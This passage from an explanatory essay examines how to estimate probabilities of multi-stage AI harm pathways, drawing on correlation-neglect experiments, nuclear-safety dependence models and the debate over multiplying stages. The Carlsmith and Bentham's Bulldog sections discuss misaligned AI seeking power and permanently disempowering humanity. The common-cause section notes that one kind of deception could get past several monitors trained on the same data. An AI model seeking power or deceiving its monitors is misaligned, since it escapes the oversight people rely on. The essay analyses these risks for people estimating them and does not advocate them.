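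Dependence can also make the product of the marginals too high. Suppose every bank has a fixed safety budget. Half the banks spend it on testing agents, so their agents are faulty with probability 0.05 and their backups are bad with probability 0.35. The other half spend it on backups, and their probabilities are reversed. Both marginals are still 0.20, and their product is 0.04. But the probability of both failings is 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175 at either kind of bank, so multiplying the marginals gives more than double the correct figure. Here a bank with a faulty agent is less likely than average to have bad backups. In an AI pathway, an early incident alarming enough to make everybody tighten their defences could have the same effect. A shared cause that makes failures occur together is the more obvious worry when one organisation or safety culture is responsible for every stage, but an analyst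 has to argue for the direction of the dependence in each case.

### Whether people notice

Correlation neglect means treating pieces of evidence, or events, as independent when they share a source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the economists Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found it in many of the people they tested, even though the common source was in plain view.

Enke and Zimmermann asked subjects in Bonn to estimate an unknown number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate of it. One group saw the four estimates directly. The other group saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. In one example, the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. A subject who understood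 the set-up could undo the averaging (twice 10.5, minus 12, is 9) and get the mean of the four original estimates, 7.75. Simply averaging the numbers on the screen would give 9.88 instead, because every one of them included A's estimate.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for the correct one, to 1, for complete neglect. The median subject scored 0.05 when the estimates were separate and 0.68 when they overlapped, with 47 people in each group. Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain the gap, because in another version the intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5 and the median subject corrected for that perfectly. Misunderstood instructions don't explain it either, since everyone first had to work out some intermediaries' reports as a test.

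Tripling the stakes left the median at 0.65, and subjects did no better in later rounds than in earlier ones. Trading did not help either. When groups of eight bought and sold assets whose value was the unknown number, the median was 0.69 and prices moved in the direction of the error. Pointing subjects to the problem did help. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do lowered the median to 0.09, and advice to recover the computers' own estimates lowered it to 0.00, as did a less complex version of the task. The size of the effect also varies with the details of the task, and a version with a different payment rule and a fourth intermediary gave 0.39.

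The medians don't show that the subjects were divided. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of person, about 17% of subjects were close to fully correct, and the other 83% had a typical score of 0.79. At that rate, a panel of six experts might include one person who notices the problem without being prompted.

In a second study by the same pair, some subjects read a newspaper article saying that a group of German research institutes jointly expected the economy to grow by 0.9% in 2012. Others also read an article saying that one member institute had forecast 1.3% a month earlier. The joint forecast already included that institute's view, and the article listed the group's members, but the second article still raised the median estimate from 0.82% to 1.10%. A panel briefed with five reports that all draw on one source would probably give that source too much weight in the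 same way.

These subjects were combining evidence about a single number, whereas a pathway consists of separate events. School applications are more like a pathway. *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman, 2024) compared how people apply when schools judge candidates separately and when all the schools use the same score.

A student can apply to two of three schools, which are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her. All three will use the same test score, which she doesn't yet know and which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The best school accepts anyone with at least 50, the middle one accepts anyone with at least 45, and the worst accepts everyone. Her marginal chance at the middle school is 0.55. But that school matters only if the best one rejects her, which means her score is below 50. Only 5 of those 50 scores would get her into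 the middle school, so she should use a chance of 0.10. Applying to the best and worst schools is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0 on average, and applying to the best and middle schools is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 2 = 1.6. If she uses 0.55 by mistake, the second plan seems to be worth 2.05, and she chooses it.

Two rejections in a row are a two-stage chain in which both stages share a cause, a low score. Multiplying the marginals gives 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, but the correct total is 0.45 because any score that fails at the middle school also fails at the best one.

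In an experiment with 165 people and randomly drawn thresholds, Rees-Jones and colleagues calculated that a subject who cared only about the average payoff would choose the two most selective schools 22 percentage points more often under separate scores than under a shared one. The actual difference was 3 points. Even when the scores were shared, probabilities calculated as if they were separate predicted people's choices well. In another experiment, with 1,999 people, they tried five ways of helping people avoid this error. Most had little effect, and the best, modelled on guidance from the British university admissions service, removed about half of the error. This result is less encouraging than the one from the hints in Bonn, and the task is more like an elicitation.

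Investors face the same difficulty when they spread money over assets that rise and fall together. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave 146 students in Berlin pairs of investment problems. Both problems in a pair allowed the same final outcomes, but the two assets were independent in one and correlated in the other. For instance, the second asset in the correlated problem might be a half-and-half mixture of the original two. A consistent person would end up with the same holdings both times. One student did so in all four pairs, and 60% of the others did so in none. Eyster and Weizsäcker estimate that about 10% handled the correlations correctly. Some of the rest may not have been thinking about probability at all, because many people split their money equally between the available options.

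Eyster and Weizsäcker also mention an earlier experiment by Kallir and Sonsino, in which participants accounted for the correlation between two assets when predicting one's return from the other's, but ignored it when investing. This is encouraging for chained estimates, where the expert answers the conditional question directly and a calculator combines the answers. However, the participants had been shown how the returns moved together, while the bank's expert has to supply that knowledge herself.

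How people receive the information also seems to matter. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer (2019), in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, asked people to divide 10,000 euros between two assets, once when the correlation between them was 0.6 and once when it was −0.6. People who read a list of the joint outcomes and their probabilities invested much the same way both times, but those who watched a series of randomly drawn joint outcomes spread their money more when the correlation was lower, as they should. This was true of both students and actual investors. With more complicated returns, however, only the bar-chart version of the draws had a clear effect. A panel might learn more from seeing fifty imaginary banks one after another, each with its own mixture of failings, than from reading a paragraph about carelessness.

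Experts can overstate the dependence between stages as well as neglect it. Werner and colleagues list illusory correlation among the biases that affect experts. People with this bias believe in a connection before they look, and the facts don't support it. Werner and colleagues also warn that experts set a conditional probability too high when they think one event causes the other. An expert with a convincing explanation of how a faulty agent corrupts the backups may overshoot 0.55.

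### How nuclear engineers allow for dependence

Safety analysts at nuclear plants met this problem decades ago, because the same operator often performs several steps in a row. An operator who misreads one instrument because of tiredness may well misread the next. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) offers five levels of dependence. The analyst starts with k, the probability that a step would fail if it were independent of the others. She then picks a level based on how close the step is to the previous one in time and place, and whether their functions are related. That level determines the probability that the step fails given that the previous one failed.

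Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the handbook's equations and show that all five have one form:

P(next step fails | previous step failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the previous failure makes no difference, and at 1 it makes the next failure certain. The table gives the results for k = 0.20. Its last column applies the same degree of dependence to both later stages of the bank's pathway.

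| Level | a | Equation | Result for k = 0.20 | Bank's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.020 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.072 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The correct total, 0.044, lies between the totals given by the moderate and high levels. Working backwards from the correct conditional probabilities gives a weight of 0.25 for the checks and 0.44 for the backups. The weight grows along the chain because each failure adds evidence of carelessness. THERP's equations account only for the previous step, so an analyst who applies one level throughout will miss that growth.

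The levels have a much stronger effect on small probabilities, which are the usual kind in a nuclear plant. For a k of 0.001, even low dependence gives 0.051, about fifty times as much. An analyst who admits any dependence can't go below 0.05 for the later step, whatever k is. This helps keep long products of small probabilities from becoming implausibly low. Some analysts also set a minimum for the joint probability of a whole string of human errors, because they don't believe that any crew is as reliable as the multiplication implies.

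The weights are little more than convention. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, yet the field has used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park have begun revising them using data from student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For eight pairs of steps, they estimate weights from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate is based on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both steps failed.

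The estimates also depend heavily on k. Yang and Park assumed that the failure rates in their data already included some dependence, so they borrowed a k of 0.001 from another method. That seems low for students who failed one step in about a third of trials. If k for that step were 0.33, its weight in one pair would drop from 53% to about 30%. The early results may show that dependence between successive errors is often stronger than "moderate", but they aren't yet enough to derive better weights.

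A newer method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, relies less on fixed levels. The analyst first identifies what connects two human failures and decides whether they are independent, completely dependent or something in between. For cases in between, she can either make a quick, rough estimate or work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task and estimate the probability of the second failure under those conditions. This method suits AI elicitation better because the analyst has to name the connection.

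Engineers call the same problem in equipment common-cause failure. A plant may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance error can disable both. In the simplest treatment, the beta-factor model, engineers assume that a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both pumps. If each pump fails with probability 0.01 and β is 0.10, shared causes disable both with probability 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each pump fails separately with probability 0.009, so both fail separately with probability 0.009², or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.0011, about eleven times the 0.0001 that independence would give.

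A third identical pump would hardly help, because it would shrink the second term almost to nothing but leave the 0.001 from shared causes. The same applies when an AI developer adds a third monitoring system trained on the same data as the first two. If one kind of deception gets past all of them, the total stops falling no matter how many monitors the developer adds.

Someone running an AI elicitation can record a judgement about dependence for every pair of stages, as the engineers do, and use the THERP table to see how much a given level of dependence would matter. The probability entered into the equations must take no account of the earlier failures. If the bank's expert has already answered the conditional question with 0.40, applying the moderate equation would raise it to 0.49 and count the bank's carelessness twice.

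### Errors that go together

An expert's errors can be connected even when the events are not. Suppose an expert fully understands the difference between careful and careless banks but is too pessimistic about bankers, so each of her conditional answers is a quarter too high. She gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.69, for a total of 0.086, nearly double the correct 0.044. A more optimistic colleague, whose answers are all a fifth too low, gives 0.16, 0.32 and 0.44, for a total of 0.0225. Each expert's errors compound because one attitude shifts all three answers in the same direction. If an expert were a quarter too high on one stage and a fifth too low on another, the two errors would cancel exactly.

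Both experts account for the dependence between the stages, raising their answers along the chain in the right proportions. Conversely, three stages at three unrelated companies might be independent events, so that multiplying the marginal probabilities is correct, but an optimist would still put all three too low.

Dependence between events and dependence between errors need different remedies. Correct conditional answers already account for dependence between events, so the chain rule needs no further adjustment. Dependence between errors affects how far the total could be from the truth, so it matters when an analyst puts a range around the total or compares experts who disagree. Asking the pessimist to think harder about carelessness would only raise her figures further. A coherence check would not reveal her error either, because 0.25, 0.50 and 0.69 are as coherent as the correct answers.

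## The dispute over multiplying stages

Some critics think multiplying stages gives estimates that are too low so consistently that nobody should use the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this criticism in a Facebook post in early 2016 and named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In his description, someone breaks an event into stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. The procedure looks respectable because it seems to guard against the conjunction error.

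Yudkowsky finds several faults in multiplying stage probabilities. People multiply absolute probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. Even those who know the rule update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their estimates less than experiencing it would. They often treat every listed stage as necessary when the outcome could happen another way. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages drives the product towards zero for any outcome, and motivated sceptics will be tempted to add stages.

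Middling answers can greatly distort the final estimate even when each one sounds confident. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.90 is divided into 24 stages. The stage probabilities must then average about 0.996. An expert who feels she can't go above 0.95, and gives that answer for every stage, will report 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because they have learned to distrust any answer of 90%. He advises against estimating probabilities by multiplying stages and writes that he has never done it.

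### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. By Yudkowsky's account, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each 50%, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of the nomination at 74%. At 50% each, the two remaining stages would have given him a 25% chance. Matching the market required something like 90% and 80%, which Yudkowsky says would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. He suspects that Silver estimated the late stages by picturing Trump as he was in August 2015, not a Trump who had already won a string of primaries.

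The market price differs slightly from the number Silver needed, which was the chance that Trump would pass the last two stages given only that he had passed the first four. By March 2016 the bettors also knew by what margins he had passed them and against which rivals. He could have scraped through those four stages and come out weak, so the right figure in August 2015 could have been below 74%. It is still hard to believe that it was as low as 25%.

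Correcting only the last two stages would still have left the forecast too low. With 74% for the pair and 50% for each of the first four stages, the total is 4.6%. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as writing afterwards that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. To reach 12%, the first four stages would have needed to average 63%. That is a small change to each answer, so each of Silver's figures could have seemed reasonable on its own.

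Trump won the nomination, which is limited evidence against the 2% estimate. If one forecaster gave him a 2% chance and another gave him 12%, his victory favours the second by 6 to 1. Someone who had trusted the first forecaster ten times as much should still trust the first slightly more. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) lists a similar point among those Silver made in his own defence, that the nomination was just one event.

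The outcome also doesn't show what Silver's mistake was. He mostly blamed the lack of a statistical model. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, explains that FiveThirtyEight had turned subjective odds into percentages because the modern nomination process began only in 1972 and provides little data. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that clear signs had long pointed to Trump and that Silver went beyond the data. If Wang is right, Silver might have been just as wrong if he had guessed the overall probability directly.

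### The case for decomposing

The chain rule is valid, and some defenders of the method jokingly use the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that it is invalid. They accept that people mistake optional stages for required ones and estimate conditional probabilities badly. But they object to the label "multiple stage fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate by counting its stages instead of finding the bad number. Several commenters on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay made the same objection.

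They had in mind Yudkowsky's treatment of Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that his figures were conditional, as a footnote had stated. For instance, he gave little weight to the danger that simulating a brain would cost too much, because a world that had reached that stage would have cheap, powerful computers. He left out alternative routes because he thought them negligible, and put the chance of physical revival, without scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1%. He concedes that it is really hard to absorb an imagined series of successes, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admits that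 several catch-all "other" entries in his first list together gave a 75% chance of failure, a fault he corrected in a later version.

In Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, six people answered the same long list of questions. Their estimates of the chance that cryonics would work ranged from about 1 in 1,500 to 65%, so a long list evidently doesn't push everyone's estimate towards zero. The most optimistic of the six assigned zero probability to one of the main worries, that current freezing methods fail to preserve enough of the brain. Six people are too few to show how common such confidence is.

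Kaufman's evidence for multiplying stages comes from businesses, which often estimate what share of people will get through each step of a sale and multiply the shares. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count its customers at every step, so its success supports multiplying measured rates, while the estimates for an AI pathway are judgements.

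Skilled forecasters are a closer comparison. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled in the discussion of Kaufman's reply that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This could plausibly help them because, in world politics, people tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive first event will lead to something dramatic, such as a border clash leading to war, and asking about the steps in between lowers the estimate. However, another forecaster remembers no chain longer than four stages. These are recollections, and they don't compare the same forecasters' results with and without stages.

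In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defends the method on different grounds. He argues that using very few premises, or guessing the probability of the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions must hold for the conclusion to be true. He adds that a bias in one method of estimation doesn't make another method better, and that some events do require many things to happen. He later gave the extreme example of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery. Estimating the probability of that whole scenario without considering its parts would discard information.

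Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If several stages depend on one underlying fact, that fact should become a premise. In Silver's case, the forecaster would ask how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win the nomination if he was and if he wasn't.

Listing alternative routes to a harm can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose an analyst names ten routes and gives each a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten depend on the same unlikely condition, the true figure could be close to 10%. People who argue this way seldom write the numbers down. They call the case for a conclusion "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to feel that the conclusion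 must be likely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

AI researchers have argued over Carlsmith's estimate more than any other. It concerns systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. He calls a system "misaligned" if it would seek power in ways its makers did not intend. The table gives his 2021 probabilities, each of which assumes that the premises above it are true. It also gives the 2023 figures of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

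| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
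| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith reported a total of about 5% and said that he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. With low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He added the new total to the report without new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of those estimates had changed.

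He had anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and tried a version with three premises. He assigned 65% to feasibility, 35% to the difficulty of alignment and 20% to the catastrophe, which again multiply to about 5%. He warned that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He points out that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will tend towards a total of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-stage format.

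Carlsmith's figures fit this suspicion poorly. His six answers range from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of 61%. If the format had determined the total, cutting the premises from six to three should have raised it several times over, but it hardly changed. That may be because he already knew his first total, in which case the comparison supports neither man.

Soares makes a better case about conditioning. He argues that if the first few stages somebody named in advance come true, then whatever produced the list was probably at least partly right, and the later stages deserve much higher probabilities. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested several facts that might connect his premises, including very fast AI progress, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. Soares also thinks that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without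 also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith answered that he had been considering a change to his fifth premise to reflect this. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%.

They also disagreed about whether the long chain of conditions should lead to catastrophe or to survival. Carlsmith had restated his argument as the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, and got 95%. Soares objected that in this version the failure of any one premise is enough for safety, so middling answers push the total up towards 63 in 64. For contrast, he invented a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to 22.5%. Soares stressed that these were not his numbers, and Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three conditions.

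That reply applies to both chains. If Carlsmith's route to catastrophe has a probability of 5% and Soares's route to survival has a probability of 22.5%, the remaining 72.5% covers futures that fit neither description. The risk could be anywhere from 5% to 77.5%, but building both chains at least shows how much probability they leave out.

### What the reviewers' answers can show

Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, paid for outside reviews of his report, which are collected in Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The reviewers' overall risk estimates range from philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77%, a ratio of nearly four million.

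The stages make it easy to locate some of these disagreements, which the totals alone would not. Leopold Aschenbrenner's total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet he gave the same answers on incentives, alignment and trillion-dollar damage. The whole gap came from the other three premises. He gave 25% for feasibility by 2070 where Carlsmith had 65%, 20% for the loss of human power where Carlsmith had 40%, and 50% for calling that loss a catastrophe where Carlsmith had 95%.

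Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of stages might have biased him downwards, even if the argument does need them all. He may be right, but people also tend to overrate an unlikely sequence when they judge it as a whole, so such a gap doesn't show which figure is wrong.

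In 2023, Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the forecasting tournament, put Carlsmith's premises to 21 superforecasters. It asked each of them whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the figure they would have given directly, a comparison Garfinkel had made by accident. The panel's overall figure was 1%. Multiplying the medians in the table gives only 0.2%, because the median of many products need not equal the product of the medians. On a shorter chain, the panel gave 40% to human-level AI by 2070 and, if that happened, 6% to a catastrophe from AI beyond human control by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. The shorter chain gave a higher total, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it also allowed 130 more years and used different definitions.

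Reviewers who give one premise a higher probability tend to give the others higher probabilities too. In 2023, an analyst correlated the reviewers' answers for all 15 pairs of the six premises and found 13 positive correlations. If the correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time. But they are not independent, because each premise appears in five pairs. The sample was also only about a dozen people, and one of them, Soares, had answered three questions instead of six. The analyst split his merged answers evenly among the stages, which by itself makes the answers for those stages move together.

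Even a strong correlation would not prove that any reviewer had conditioned wrongly. The pessimist and the optimist who judged the bank both allowed for dependence, yet their answers correlate perfectly. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks that institutions usually fail will give high figures for both reckless deployment and a botched response, and may have conditioned both correctly. Correlations could be near zero even if every reviewer had made Yudkowsky's first mistake. This would happen if they all gave marginal figures instead of conditional ones, and the figures for each stage varied between reviewers for unrelated reasons.

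Differences between people therefore can't show how any one person reasons. To find that out, an analyst has to ask the same reviewer about a late stage twice, once assuming the earlier stages have happened and once without that assumption, and measure how much the answer changes.

### Ten factors for 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten conditional probabilities and get 0.4%. They use more stages than Carlsmith and reach a lower total, but the event they estimate, transformative AGI, need not be harmful. They define it as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and that is already deployed at scale. The judges of the essay contest they entered had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

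They knew of the objection and admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer the two usual criticisms by saying that their stages are generic enough to cover any likely route, and that they did condition each stage on the success of the earlier ones. In a world on course for AGI, they expect much faster construction of chip factories, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war. This is a fair point against Yudkowsky, because conditioning on earlier success can make later stages less likely as well as more likely.

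No one can score the forecast before 2043, but more than three years have passed since they made it.

| Factor | 2023 figure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Higher: AI agents do long stretches of expert work in software and mathematics |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | Higher where a computer can check the answers, unclear where feedback is slow |
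| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Higher, at least for desk work |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Success with text and code settles little |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Higher, if AI needs less computation than they assumed |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Open: demands for limits have grown, and development continues |
| No delay on the advice of AI itself | 90% | Barely tested |
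| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | None so far |

The cost factor lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They put computers five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost efficiency and expect them to gain no more than two. To be cheap enough, a machine would then have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They are 80% sure that the computation a machine needs is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. A bell curve with that spread has about 17% of its area below one thousandth, close to their estimate of 16%.

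Language models suggest that the brain is a poor guide to how much computation such a system needs. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) needs about 200 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, at least five million times fewer than their estimate for the brain. Software already does skilled desk work with this little computation, which is strong evidence that 16% was too low, even though a system able to do nearly every job might need far more.

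The same evidence bears on chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing will be easy if AGI needs about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion, and they name computing needs as their largest uncertainty here. This stage assumes that running costs have already fallen below $25 an hour, which in their model mostly happens when computing needs are small. Their 46% estimate may not fully account for this. They could answer that replacing most human labour takes an enormous number of machines, however little computing each one needs.

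The last five factors multiply to 38%. If the danger of derailment were spread evenly over the years to 2043, reaching December 2026 without a derailment would raise this figure to about 45%. The rise should be smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect much of the danger to come when AGI is close.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader today gave the first three factors 95%, 80% and 70% and left the other seven unchanged. The total would be 5.5%, about 14 times the original. Setting the chips and power factor to 80% as well would make it 9.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers and predicted that they would find it difficult to get above 10%. Getting there is now much less difficult, though robots and the breadth of "nearly all valuable tasks" still keep the total low.

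The three software factors have all moved in the same direction since 2023, and a single underestimate of how fast AI would improve could explain this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say their total was much lower than their intuitive estimate, as Garfinkel said of his.

### An exchange over five stages

The argument flared up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control at 2.6%, using five ways in which the world might escape:

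- Nobody ever builds such AI (10%).
- Ordinary training makes it safe enough (70%).
- If that fails, better alignment methods work (70%).
- If those fail too, an alarming near miss leads people to shut it down (60%).
- If they don't, the AI still proves unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The risk is the chance that all five escapes fail, 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because each figure assumed that the earlier escapes had failed. He also contrasted his estimate with Silver's forecast, arguing that a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas misaligned AI would not make everyone's death close to certain.

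Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that people can say they have conditioned their probabilities without having done so. He accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three of Yudkowsky's main errors, and objects in particular to applying general scepticism about predictions at every step. In his example, someone divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one. The resulting chance of extinction is 63%. The arithmetic is the same as in the review, but this chain multiplies chances of survival, so the estimate is biased towards doom.

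He also lists routes to disaster that the five escapes don't cover. People could misuse an AI that obeys them, humans could gradually lose influence to AI competitors, or one rogue system could do the damage while most others caused no harm. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put the risk from misuse at 8%, more than three times his figure for misalignment, so the omission matters much more for an estimate of total AI risk than for one of misalignment alone.

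Conditioning matters most for the second 70%, the chance that better methods make AI safe after ordinary training has failed. That failure would suggest the problem is probably harder than it looked, so better methods would be less likely to solve it. Bentham's Bulldog may have already allowed for this, for example by starting at 90% before assuming any failure and then lowering his estimate to 70%. If 70% was his estimate before assuming any failure, it should be lower. Reducing it to 40% doubles the total risk to 5.2%, and also reducing the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 30% raises the total to 9.1%. Harms and Bentham's Bulldog could have settled whether he updated by writing down his unconditional estimate for better methods.

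### Arithmetic and evidence

Nobody in the dispute denies the arithmetic part of Yudkowsky's charge. Multiplying the stages' marginal probabilities doesn't generally give the total probability, and a single chain of stages leaves out harm that arrives by other routes. An expert who never assigns a stage more than 90% also can't get above 35% for ten stages, whatever the true probability is.

Evidence is needed to show whether experts update too little on imagined successes, avoid high answers that the facts justify, or add stages to support a conclusion they already hold. Laboratory studies have found related errors in people judging chips, candies and correlated test scores, but not in experts working through a long conditional chain. Among the forecasts in this dispute, only Silver's has a known outcome. There are also few comparisons between two estimates by the same person, and their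 results differ. Garfinkel's product was about a fifth of what he had expected. Soares tried all six of Carlsmith's premises and got 69% instead of 77%, a drop he had predicted before doing the calculation. Carlsmith got 5% both ways.

Kaufman ended his 2016 reply by asking for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. A proper test would take questions that resolve within a year or so and give each one to some forecasters in three stages and to others in six. It would need many questions, especially when the overall probabilities are low. Among 50 events that forecasters put at 2% each, about one should happen if the forecasts are right, and about five if the true rate is 10%.

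## Dividing a pathway into stages

Nobody has run that test, so an analyst who divides a pathway today has to rely on engineering practice and on experiments with simpler tasks. She has to divide the pathway before any expert gives a number, and if she overlooks a route to the harm, the experts probably won't add it.

### From the harm back to the first stage

An analyst can build a pathway forwards from a first fault to its consequences, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree, by asking at each point what must have happened just before. Working backwards limits her to events that the harm requires. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training manual from the US nuclear regulator, explains the backward method in detail, and much of it applies to AI harms. The steps for the bank are as follows.

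1. State the harm, the date and the population. "Loses customer records" could mean one account or all of them. A better version is the permanent loss of at least 1% of customer records, between 1 January and 31 December, at a bank of this size that is giving an AI agent access to its accounts. The analyst also decides where the bank ends, for example whether it includes the outside firm that stores its backups.
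2. Work back to the events that the harm requires, one step at a time. The bank loses records permanently only if something destroys them and it can't restore them. It might fail to restore them because the copies are damaged, or because the copies are fine but nobody can find the key that unlocks them. An analyst who jumps straight to damaged copies will miss the lost key. Vesely and colleagues call this the "Think Small" rule.
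3. Test whether each event is necessary by asking if the harm could happen without it. Then ask whether all the events together are enough. An agent that only miscalculates fees will never destroy a record, so S1 has to mean an agent with a fault that damages records. Otherwise the pathway needs another stage.
4. Put the stages in order. Since any order gives the same total, the analyst can choose the one that makes the questions easiest, which is usually the order of cause and effect. If the harm itself depends on the sequence, the definition has to include it. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a Civil War general who sent three messengers with successive versions of an order. All three arrived, but in the wrong sequence, and the battle suffered for it.
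5. Write criteria by which a stranger could say whether each event happened. Vesely and colleagues ask for both what is wrong and when. "The checks are weak" is too vague. "On the day the agent starts work, the bank's checks would not raise an alarm within 24 hours of the first wrongly deleted record" is clear enough, and an auditor could test it by deleting records in a copy of the system.
6. List the other routes to the same harm, such as ransomware, a fire, or an employee who gives a sound agent a destructive instruction. Any route that might add noticeably to the total needs its own pathway.
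7. Add a leak term, which is the probability that the harm arrives by a route the model does not list.

### Joining the events

In a diagram of a pathway, events meet at nodes, and the arithmetic depends on the kind of node. An AND node requires all its events, so its formula is the chain rule. For two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

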